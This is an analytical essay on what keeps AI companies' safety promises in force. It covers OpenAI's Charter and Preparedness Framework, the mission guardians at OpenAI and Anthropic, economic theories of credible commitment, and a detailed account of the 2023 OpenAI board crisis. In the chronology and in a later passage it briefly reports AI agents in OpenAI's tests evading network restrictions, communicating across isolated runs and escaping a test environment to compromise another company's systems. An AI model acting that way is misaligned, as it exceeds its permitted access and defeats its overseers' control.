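# What makes AI companies' safety commitments last: governance structures or safety culture?

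## What have AI companies promised, and what is supposed to make the promises last?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to limit, delay or govern their own work for the sake of safety or a stated mission. Most come from the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet; and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies also compete for customers and capital, and the sums have grown very large. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A company with bills of that size loses more from delaying a product than a small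 research laboratory does, and some of the best-known promises were made when the companies were small research laboratories.

Observers disagree about what makes companies keep their promises under that pressure. Some trust governance structure, meaning the legal arrangements that decide who can appoint, remove or overrule a company's leaders. Others look to safety culture, the shared norms and habits by which people in an organisation treat risk, raise concerns and act on them. Others look to leadership belief, meaning what the chief executive and founders think about the risk and about keeping the promise.

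### Four kinds of promise

Mission promises state whom a company works for and how it will behave as the technology matures. The best-known example is the OpenAI Charter of 2018, which declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter also contains an unusual clause, often known as stop-and-assist. OpenAI was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project."

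Taken literally, this promise commits OpenAI to stop competing when winning would be worth most. It is also very hard to enforce. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and gave only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or name an outside judge, so OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival qualified.

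Threshold promises are more concrete. A company names dangerous capabilities in advance and says which safeguards it will have in place, or what work it will stop, when a model acquires them. It sets this out in a frontier safety framework, which OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, summarises the framework's central commitment as a halt to further development once OpenAI assesses a model as having "critical" capability in biological and chemical research, cyber operations or AI research. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Outsiders can therefore read the rule, but they usually have to trust the company's assessment of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

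Resource promises concern money, computing power or staff. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains a fairly strict one. OpenAI's for-profit company must give its parent nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* is much looser, mentioning investment of engineering work, time and computing resources in higher safety standards but giving no amounts in that passage. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the nonprofit committed $25 billion to charitable causes in October 2025 without a time frame. In 2026 the nonprofit also pledged $1 billion over the next year, and only this smaller pledge can become overdue. Neither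 pledge promises staff or computing power for checking OpenAI's own models.

Some promises give outsiders access to a company, which lets them check whether it is keeping its other promises. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations that study AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, cooling-off periods and publication. The arrangement is a pilot and is too new to have a track record.

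### The legal devices

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors choose the chief executive. Explaining its own structure in 2023, Anthropic argued that all the main ways of holding directors accountable push them towards the stockholders' financial interests, while the general public, which would bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI system, has no way to hold them accountable. Lawyers have several ways to change this.

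The mildest of these structures is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Directors of a PBC can turn down a profitable release for the public's sake without breaching their legal duty. In The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability identifies a weakness in this form, that the board itself decides how to weigh the competing interests. Anthropic similarly concedes that the law permits its directors to make public-minded decisions but does not make them answerable to the public. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the duty more strongly, stating that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission". Both descriptions can be true, but because only stockholders can enforce the requirement,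 it works in practice much like a permission.

A mission guardian, a body with legal power over a company and a duty to a mission instead of to investors, goes further. At OpenAI the guardian is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. Its control comes from a special class of stock, Class N. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, holding that stock gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, along with the power to remove them, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. The Foundation's board also decides whether to give up the stock. OpenAI has promised to keep this arrangement, announcing in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay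 in control and adding, "That will not change."

Anthropic's mission guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees hold a special class of stock for the trust's purpose, not for their own benefit. The Tech Portal reported that at the November 2026 listing, the trust's single share elected four of seven directors, while the company's founders held another special share that carried 50.1% of the vote. In 2023 Anthropic also described an override clause, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change or end the trust's powers. The company justified the clause by saying that the trust was an experiment and might need repair, and said that the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew.

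The last mechanism is a board committee with a veto. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the Foundation's board, can require safety measures or halt a model release. According to the memorandum, it can do so even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, and on safety and security questions the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed. By contrast, the powers Anthropic described for its trust are to choose and remove directors and to receive notice of major corporate changes, so the trust can affect a release decision only through the people it puts on the board.

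### Safety culture and leadership belief

The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to describe what the plant had lacked, apart from the faults in the reactor's design. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that give safety issues the attention their significance warrants. An operator can have a complete rulebook and still have a poor safety culture if the people on shift treat the rules as an obstacle to finishing the job.

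Researchers have since applied the idea to many other accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews disasters such as Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX, and argues that in such cases people knew of the hazards beforehand but the organisation did not act on them. It attributes this failure to habits including a culture of "no bad news", permanent rush, short-term financial thinking, and carrying out risk management procedures for their own sake. Because the review starts from disasters, it cannot show how often other organisations with the same habits avoided them. The paper also lists weak internal controls and bad incentives, which suggests that culture and structure are less separate in working organisations than people debating AI companies tend to assume.

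There are two reasons to treat leadership belief separately from culture, although it could count as part of culture because leaders set much of an organisation's tone. First, staff norms spread across hundreds or thousands of people and can outlast any one of them, whereas a chief executive can leave or have a change of conviction within a month. Promises upheld by staff norms should therefore survive a new chief executive, while those that depend on the chief executive's belief may not. Second, leaders and staff can disagree. Anthropic exists because of such a disagreement. Its founders were OpenAI researchers who, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), worried that OpenAI under its chief executive Sam Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely. When they left and started Anthropic, their beliefs became those of its leadership.

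### What it means for a promise to persist

A commitment persists if it stays in force and the company follows it even when doing so puts the company at a disadvantage. The wording of a commitment can change without the company's conduct changing, and vice versa.

A company's conduct can change while its written commitments stay the same, and the reverse can also happen. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for the first in its handling of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached a critical level, but it gave its model Astra that designation without having changed the text since April 2025. OpenAI had announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and it slowed some training in the meantime. The mission statement is an example of the reverse. OpenAI's 2024 tax filing dropped the word "safely" from it, which the scholar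 in The Conversation considers a significant shift. Yet the safety committee kept its power to stop a release, and the 2025 memorandum put that power into an agreement with a state. Judging by the mission statement alone, OpenAI's safety commitments would seem to be shrinking across the board, which is at least too simple.

Then there are open revisions, which are harder to judge. A company that learns something may be right to drop a precaution. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) OpenAI had been nervous about releasing. He now calls the worry misplaced and credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and learning from their use. This may well be a fair account. But any company that finds a promise inconvenient can tell a similar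 story, and so the label "update" settles nothing by itself. Four tests help to separate a reasoned update from erosion:

- Cost. Did keeping the promise cost the company anything at the time, such as a delayed release, lost revenue or ground lost to a rival? If not, the promise is untested, and its survival is no evidence for any theory of why promises survive.
- Conduct. What did the company do when the occasion came, and who besides the company can confirm it? Sworn testimony and the findings of outside assessors count for more than the company's own announcements.
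- Strength of the text. Set the old wording beside the new. The promise has weakened if a duty has become an option, if it covers fewer models, or if the power to judge compliance has moved closer to management.
- Reasons and timing. Did the company announce the change, explain it with evidence that a stranger could check, and do so before the promise became expensive? A silent change, or one made on the eve of a launch, looks like erosion.

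The stop-and-assist clause shows how the tests work on a real case. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, but the clause seems to have survived. The memorandum with California obliges the company to publish the Charter, which contains the clause, and describes it as the principles that the company "will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain reads this as a duty to adopt the Charter, but the memorandum's verb is "publish", which is weaker. In April 2026 Altman set out five principles that guide OpenAI's work, and they did not include the stop-and-assist clause. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival, but OpenAI's website still carried the full Charter two months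 later.

OpenAI has never publicly recognised a rival as meeting the clause's conditions, so its willingness to make the sacrifice the clause calls for is untested. It has also fallen short of its own standard for explaining changes. In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's operating principles change, but he did not mention the clause or explain why he left it out. The original text is intact, so the promise is still in force on paper, but it is unclear whether the company still means it.

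Passing all four tests would still not show who made the company keep its promises. Kolter also testified that his committee met no pushback when it asked for delays. This could be because the veto is so strong that nobody bothers to resist it, but it could equally be because the managers were content to wait. In that case, their beliefs or their staff's habits may have led the company to keep its promises, and the veto has not yet been tested against real opposition.

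### Chronology

- 2015: OpenAI begins as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft makes an initial investment of $1 billion.
- 2021: Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei start Anthropic.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the details of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
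- November 2023: The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismisses Altman, who returns as chief executive within days.
- September 2024: The nonprofit's board sets out the authority of the Safety and Security Committee in a written consent.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring after agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware; the nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit becomes a PBC.
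- April 2026: Altman publishes *Our principles*.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of another company, the AI platform Hugging Face.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI announces its first embedded outside assessors.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq.

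## Why would a legal structure or a culture hold a company to its word?

The unopposed delays at OpenAI fit every explanation of why companies keep promises. We can tell the explanations apart only when keeping a promise would hurt the company and some people inside it want to break the promise. Economists and lawyers developed most of the relevant theory to explain why kings, merchants and employers keep their word, long before AI companies existed.

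### Tying one's own hands

A person who makes a promise may no longer want to keep it when the time comes, and everyone can see this in advance. Economists call a promise credible if the promiser has made sure that breaking it would leave them worse off than keeping it. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) describes business partners who do this with "hostages", valuable things the promiser stands to lose. Suppose a supplier is about to build a factory that can serve only one customer. Once the factory is built, the customer can demand lower prices, because the supplier has nowhere else to sell. If the customer pays for part of the factory first, it also loses money when the deal collapses, so the supplier can safely build. The hostage makes cheating less rewarding. The supplier can also learn something from the offer, since a customer who planned to cheat would be reluctant to make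 it.

An AI company that gives outsiders the power to remove its directors has done something similar, with its managers' jobs as the hostage. The comparison is imperfect because a cheated supplier notices the loss and has good reason to react, whereas most of the people whom a dangerous model would harm have no contract with the company. A mission guardian has to hold the hostage for them. Guardians with no money at stake are hard to tempt with profit, but they also gain nothing personally from a fight with management, so the arrangement depends on how seriously they take their duty.

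North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) applies the idea of credible commitment to governments, using England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, whose winners wanted secure property and an end to confiscation by the crown. It argues that new institutions let the government commit credibly to respecting property rights, and cites the capital markets as evidence. The key point, in a passage found in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, is that rules a sovereign can readily revise have quite different effects from the same rules when nobody can revise them.

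One way to rank AI companies' promises is by who can undo them and how hard that would be. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework by itself, but it presumably needs the state's consent to rewrite its memorandum with the California Attorney General. Anthropic's trust falls somewhere in between because of its override clause, and the OpenAI Foundation's board can give up its special stock.

Making the structure permanent is risky too, because its guardians can do harm. In an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that self-appointed guardians at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's harmed both investors and the mission. Anyone who wants an unbreakable structure has to be confident that the people inside it will stay honest and competent.

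### Who would enforce the rule?

In 1997 Weingast took up the main objection, that a rule on paper needs someone able and willing to enforce it. His work with Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom on medieval trade gives an example. A ruler might promise foreign merchants safety and then find it profitable to rob one of them. A single merchant could do little about it, but a guild could withdraw all the merchants' trade at once. According to adambrown.info's summary of the argument, rulers therefore had reason to encourage guilds with "specific rights and an effective organization", because strengthening the weaker party made the rulers' own promises believable. The summary adds that guilds often became rent-seekers where they outlived their purpose.

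The guild needed both the rights and the organisation. Mission guardians at AI companies have clear legal rights, but it is less clear that they have the information, staff and allies to use them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) treat a power to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They add that a warning has little effect if its recipients don't expect an order to follow. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023. They also draw on research into organisations that adopt impressive procedures to look legitimate without changing their daily work.

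At the AI companies the gap is partly legal. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, examines who could hold Anthropic's trustees to account. Beneficiaries can sue the trustees of an ordinary trust, but a trust set up for a purpose, like Anthropic's, has no beneficiaries. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company itself can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allowed an unsafe but profitable product. Public benefit corporation law is similarly weak. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth can sue over the public purpose, and courts defer to how directors balance it against profit.

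Guardians also depend on what other people tell them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes OpenAI's arrangements as of October 2024. The chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group in consultation with the board. The group's members rotated every year and had no protection against removal. If the team that tests models found a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was meant to check the chief executive, but it relied on information from people the chief executive had chosen.

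Caputo proposes protecting safety teams from dismissal and giving them a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. He models this on the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms, can be removed only for cause, and don't depend on Congress for money. The remedy is structural, but it works by protecting knowledgeable staff, so it partly supports the view that culture matters.

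### Principles for cases nobody foresaw

Even a perfectly enforced rule covers only the situations its writers thought of. *Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 1990), the best-known economic account of culture, starts from this problem. An employment contract can't list every task and emergency in advance, so it lets one party, usually the employer, make most decisions as things come up. Employees accept this only if they trust the employer to use its authority fairly. The employer has a reason to do so as long as a good reputation is worth more than what it could gain by abusing their trust.

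In the model of Kreps (1990), reputation can keep an owner honest even if the owner cares only about money and will soon leave, because the reputation belongs to a name that the owner can sell. Suppose an owner earns 10 by dealing honestly for a year and 30 by cheating, and can then sell the name for its full price if it is clean and for nothing if it isn't. Honest dealing earns 10 plus the price of the name, and cheating earns 30, so the owner does better by staying honest if the name is worth more than 20. By the same logic, a chief executive who is about to leave but still holds shares has a reason to protect the company's good name.

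This works only if people can tell whether the owner cheated, and they may disagree about that in a situation nobody foresaw. Culture is Kreps's solution. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) describes a culture as a set of principles simple and familiar enough that everyone expects everyone else to apply them. Kreps's definition also includes the means of teaching the principles. Superiors need to know them to apply them, and subordinates need to know them to monitor their superiors. Culture in this sense concerns "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done".

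Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A promise about which models to release gives an engineer no guidance on odd traffic during a test. Either a habit of investigating small anomalies or a formal duty to do so might have helped.

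Kreps's theory offers limited reassurance about safety promises because the shared principle it describes need not be a good one. "Ship first and fix it later" can serve as a focal principle just as well as "stop when unsure", and it might be better for business. Reputation also holds a company to its promise only among people who would punish a breach. Customers buy a capable product and may neither notice nor care that the company skipped a test. Employees who joined because of the promise are more likely to enforce it, and can do so by leaving. Kreps wrote that many aspects of corporate culture fell outside the theory and that economists still lacked a framework for dealing with the unforeseen.

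### Doubts about boards, and the power of people who can leave

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that the unusual board structures of OpenAI and Anthropic will tame the profit motive. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws lessons from that year's turmoil at OpenAI. In passages that Caputo quotes and summarises, Tallarita describes both companies' structures as attempts to shield governance from profit pressure and to constrain the chief executive. He argues that no internal safety team will survive a conflict unless some power rooted in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive.

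This is not an argument for relying on culture instead. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'*, reports Tallarita's conclusion that corporate governance can't handle a potentially catastrophic risk and that governments will have to step in. Tallarita compares the controls he has in mind to those on nuclear proliferation, and sees good corporate governance as useful only during the transition. Even if he is right, it still matters which companies will keep their promises in the meantime.

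*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains more precisely why the boards might fail. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed social commitments. Suppose a company could make more money by polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers its shareholders a high price. Each shareholder owns too few shares to decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution feel no responsibility for it and sell. The board expects this and pollutes first to keep the bidder away. Directors who believe they have a legal duty to maximise profit may do the same without any bidder. The usual remedies, including those OpenAI and Anthropic chose, shift power from shareholders to a board or a controlling owner.

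*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies "may have solved for the wrong variable". They were private and had no scattered shareholders to fear, but they depended on scarce researchers and on the computing power of a few technology giants. They paid both groups, which the chapter calls superstakeholders, partly in equity, meaning a share in future profits. Employees who receive only a salary and suppliers waiting for payment usually want a stable company, because they have little to gain from a gamble. Equity gives them a share of the gains, and so a reason to favor the gamble. Ordinary shareholders can at most sell or vote, but superstakeholders can stop the work by leaving.

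OpenAI's employees held valuable shares, and the company depended heavily on Microsoft. In February 2024 the investment firm Thrive Capital bought shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and the board gave way.

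The chapter acknowledges that its account of what drove those events is speculation. People may follow a chief executive out of loyalty or because they distrust a board that hasn't explained itself, and the threat to leave looks the same whatever the motive. The chapter's argument about leverage is stronger than its argument about greed, because the board couldn't run the company without the staff, regardless of what they wanted.

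The proposed remedies would change what the superstakeholders want. A company could grant more shares to staff when it meets safety goals, but someone has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the mission would be a poor judge. Such grants also typically pay out after three years, while some dangers might take decades to appear. A company could instead borrow from socially minded lenders and pay its staff in cash. One proposed type of debt turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes everyone else's shares, but few investors with enough money would want to buy this debt.

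Anthropic has gained public shareholders since the chapter appeared, so the older form of drift could now apply to it too, although a hostile bidder would have to get past the founders' special share. Its staff and computing suppliers can still leave.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these forces combine. It is an invented illustration that comes from none of the works above, and the numbers have no empirical basis. Suppose a company's leaders keep a promise as long as

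pL + S + B > G

- G is the gain from breaking the promise.
- L is the loss to the leaders if the guardians enforce it, for example by dismissing them.
- p is the chance that enforcement succeeds.
- S is the cost that staff impose on a breach, by resigning or protesting. It is negative if staff want the promise broken and would punish leaders for keeping it.
- B is the value that the leaders themselves place on keeping the promise.

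Structure works through p and L, culture through S, and leadership belief through B. Let G be 100, L 200 and B 10.

| Situation | p | S | pL + S + B | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement, loyal staff | 0.3 | 20 | 60 + 20 + 10 = 90 | No |
| Somewhat stronger enforcement, loyal staff | 0.4 | 20 | 80 + 20 + 10 = 110 | Yes |
| Same enforcement, staff against the promise | 0.4 | −50 | 80 − 50 + 10 = 40 | No |

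The promise holds once p exceeds 0.35 if the staff are loyal to it, but p has to exceed 0.7 if they side against it. A severe penalty does little if nobody expects it. If L rises to 1,000 while p falls to 0.05, their product is only 50, less than the 80 in the second row.

A high p is hard to reach because the guardians must find out about the breach, be willing to act and have the legal power to do so, and their decision must then hold. If each of these four conditions has a 0.8 chance of being met and they are independent, p is only about 0.41.

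The formula's biggest simplification is that it treats p and S as independent, which they aren't in practice. Guardians rely on staff to tell them what is going on and to keep the company running after they dismiss someone. If the staff in the third row also threaten to quit, guardians may back down, and p could drop from 0.4 to 0.1, which would lower the total from 40 to −20. Staff can also strengthen a promise, since guardians who expect their support have much less to fear from a confrontation. North, in *Institutions*, counts both formal rules and informal constraints, such as customs and codes of conduct, as institutions. That seems right here, because the value of a guardian's legal power depends on the customs around it.

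The formula leaves out several other things. Leaders shape S through hiring, and they may influence who becomes a guardian, so B affects the other terms over time. B can also be negative, because a leader may sincerely believe that keeping a promise would let a more reckless rival take the lead. G grows when rivals speed up. The gains and losses fall on different people, so a chief executive with no shares might decide differently from one with shares worth billions. A company can also weaken a promise in many small steps, each with a gain too small to provoke anyone.

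The calculation may also misdescribe how norms work. An engineer with good safety habits doesn't weigh the pros and cons before reporting a fault. If leaders and staff mostly act this way, a promise could survive a G at which the formula predicts it would break, though it might fail suddenly once people start weighing the pros and cons.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict will happen when one element changes and the others stay the same. These predictions apply only to promises that have become burdensome to keep.

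| What changes | If structure does the work | If staff culture does the work | If leadership belief does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less committed leader takes over | The promise holds, because the guardians can still remove the leader | It holds, at least while the old staff remain | It fails at the first costly occasion |
| The guardians lose their powers | It fails at the first costly occasion | It holds | It holds |
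| Most of the staff turn over | It holds | It weakens, unless newcomers learn the old principles | It holds |

If the superstakeholder argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is right, a company's promises should weaken as the equity of its staff and suppliers becomes more valuable, even if the same people hold the same legal powers. A company that kept its promises through a tenfold rise in its share price would be evidence against the argument, provided that keeping them meant giving something up.

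Few cases clearly separate the effects of structure and culture, because the two tend to change together. Within a year, a board may lose a fight with the chief executive, new directors may arrive, and some of the safety staff may leave. A leader who wants to drop a promise may also get the structure changed first, and the broken promise then looks like the result of a weak structure. The order of events can help show which mattered. If a company was already ignoring a promise before its guardians lost their powers, the legal change can't have caused the breach. If the promise held until the legal change and failed at the next expensive decision under the same leaders and staff, the structure was probably helping to keep it.

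If p depends on S, however, the same guardian's veto should succeed where staff support it and fail where they are prepared to walk out. Looking only at legal documents would then make structures seem unpredictable. Looking only at staff surveys would also mislead, because loyal employees achieve little if nobody has the authority to act on what they report.

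## What did the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 show?

The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 was close to a direct test of whether a body charged with protecting a company's mission can prevail when the staff are ready to quit. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. Commentators have drawn very different lessons from the episode, and much of the evidence for judging between them came out only later, through depositions and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

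### The board and its powers

In the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was strategy director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company but had no board seat.

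The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. They could also dismiss the chief executive.

For most of that time the board couldn't have used the power against Altman, because too few directors would have voted to remove him. Early in 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority took five votes. Three directors then left for separate reasons, which lowered the majority to four. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Even then, the motion passed only because Sutskever and all three independent directors voted for it.

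The directors also knew little about what went on inside the company. McCauley testified that she had joined in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit structure built to resist investors, but that the structure worked only if the leadership kept the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She told the court she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, recalled "extreme concern" on the board that the company had released ChatGPT without consulting it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

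### The complaints

The case against Altman came from two of his senior colleagues. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had put her criticisms in a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes it at length. Murati complained of constant panic, shifting priorities, and a top goal of $100 million in revenue that Altman wanted to reach by whatever route. She asked him to bring his worries to her directly so that she wouldn't hear them from others.

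Sutskever took the matter to the board's independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away if he heard of them. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

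The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had also given Sutskever an account of why Altman left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, which she had heard from another executive. Sutskever didn't check it with that executive. When asked why he hadn't spoken to several people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

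The board's membership was also in dispute. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Because Sutskever had recently been willing to see Toner go, the four-member coalition that dismissed Altman was new and fragile.

### Five days in November

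On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document firing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day, minutes before it took effect. They then announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president within hours. Three senior researchers also resigned. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

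McCauley and the other directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to buy shares from employees in a deal that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

The directors looked for a solution that didn't involve Altman, and on the weekend after dismissing him they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. When executives warned the directors in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission.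 Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

The press reported on 18 November that the board had agreed in principle to resign, but it did not. On Sunday the 19th the directors said they stood by their decision, and they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Murati had already been working to bring Altman back. From Sunday evening to Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. In one, she told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

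The staff letter went out on Monday 20 November. One count from that day lists 745 of 770 employees as signatories, about 97%, while Field gives more than 750. The signatories threatened to move to the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned, and wrote that the board's conduct had "undermined our mission and company". Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

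The remaining negotiation was over who would sit on the board. By the evening of the 21st, Altman had proposed a board of three to Microsoft's leaders, in text messages described by GeekWire. D'Angelo would stay, joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Altman would return as chief executive without a seat. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered Summers too "mercurial", and Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company. Those three took over, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Brockman came back to the company without a seat, and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer and that an independent committee would oversee a review.

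### What came out later

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review between December 2023 and March 2024, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

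These findings deserve considerable weight, since WilmerHale saw far more than any outsider has. But the firm reported to a committee of the new board, which the settlement had put in place, and OpenAI published only a summary. On the same day, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored him as a director.

In May 2024, Toner said publicly that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about ChatGPT's release and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" and that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

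Several of these people testified under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which began in Oakland on 28 April 2026. McCauley described resistance to oversight, dishonesty, and a "toxic culture" in which others copied it. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, but that she had wanted him to stay because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever confirmed his memo and said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked about the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

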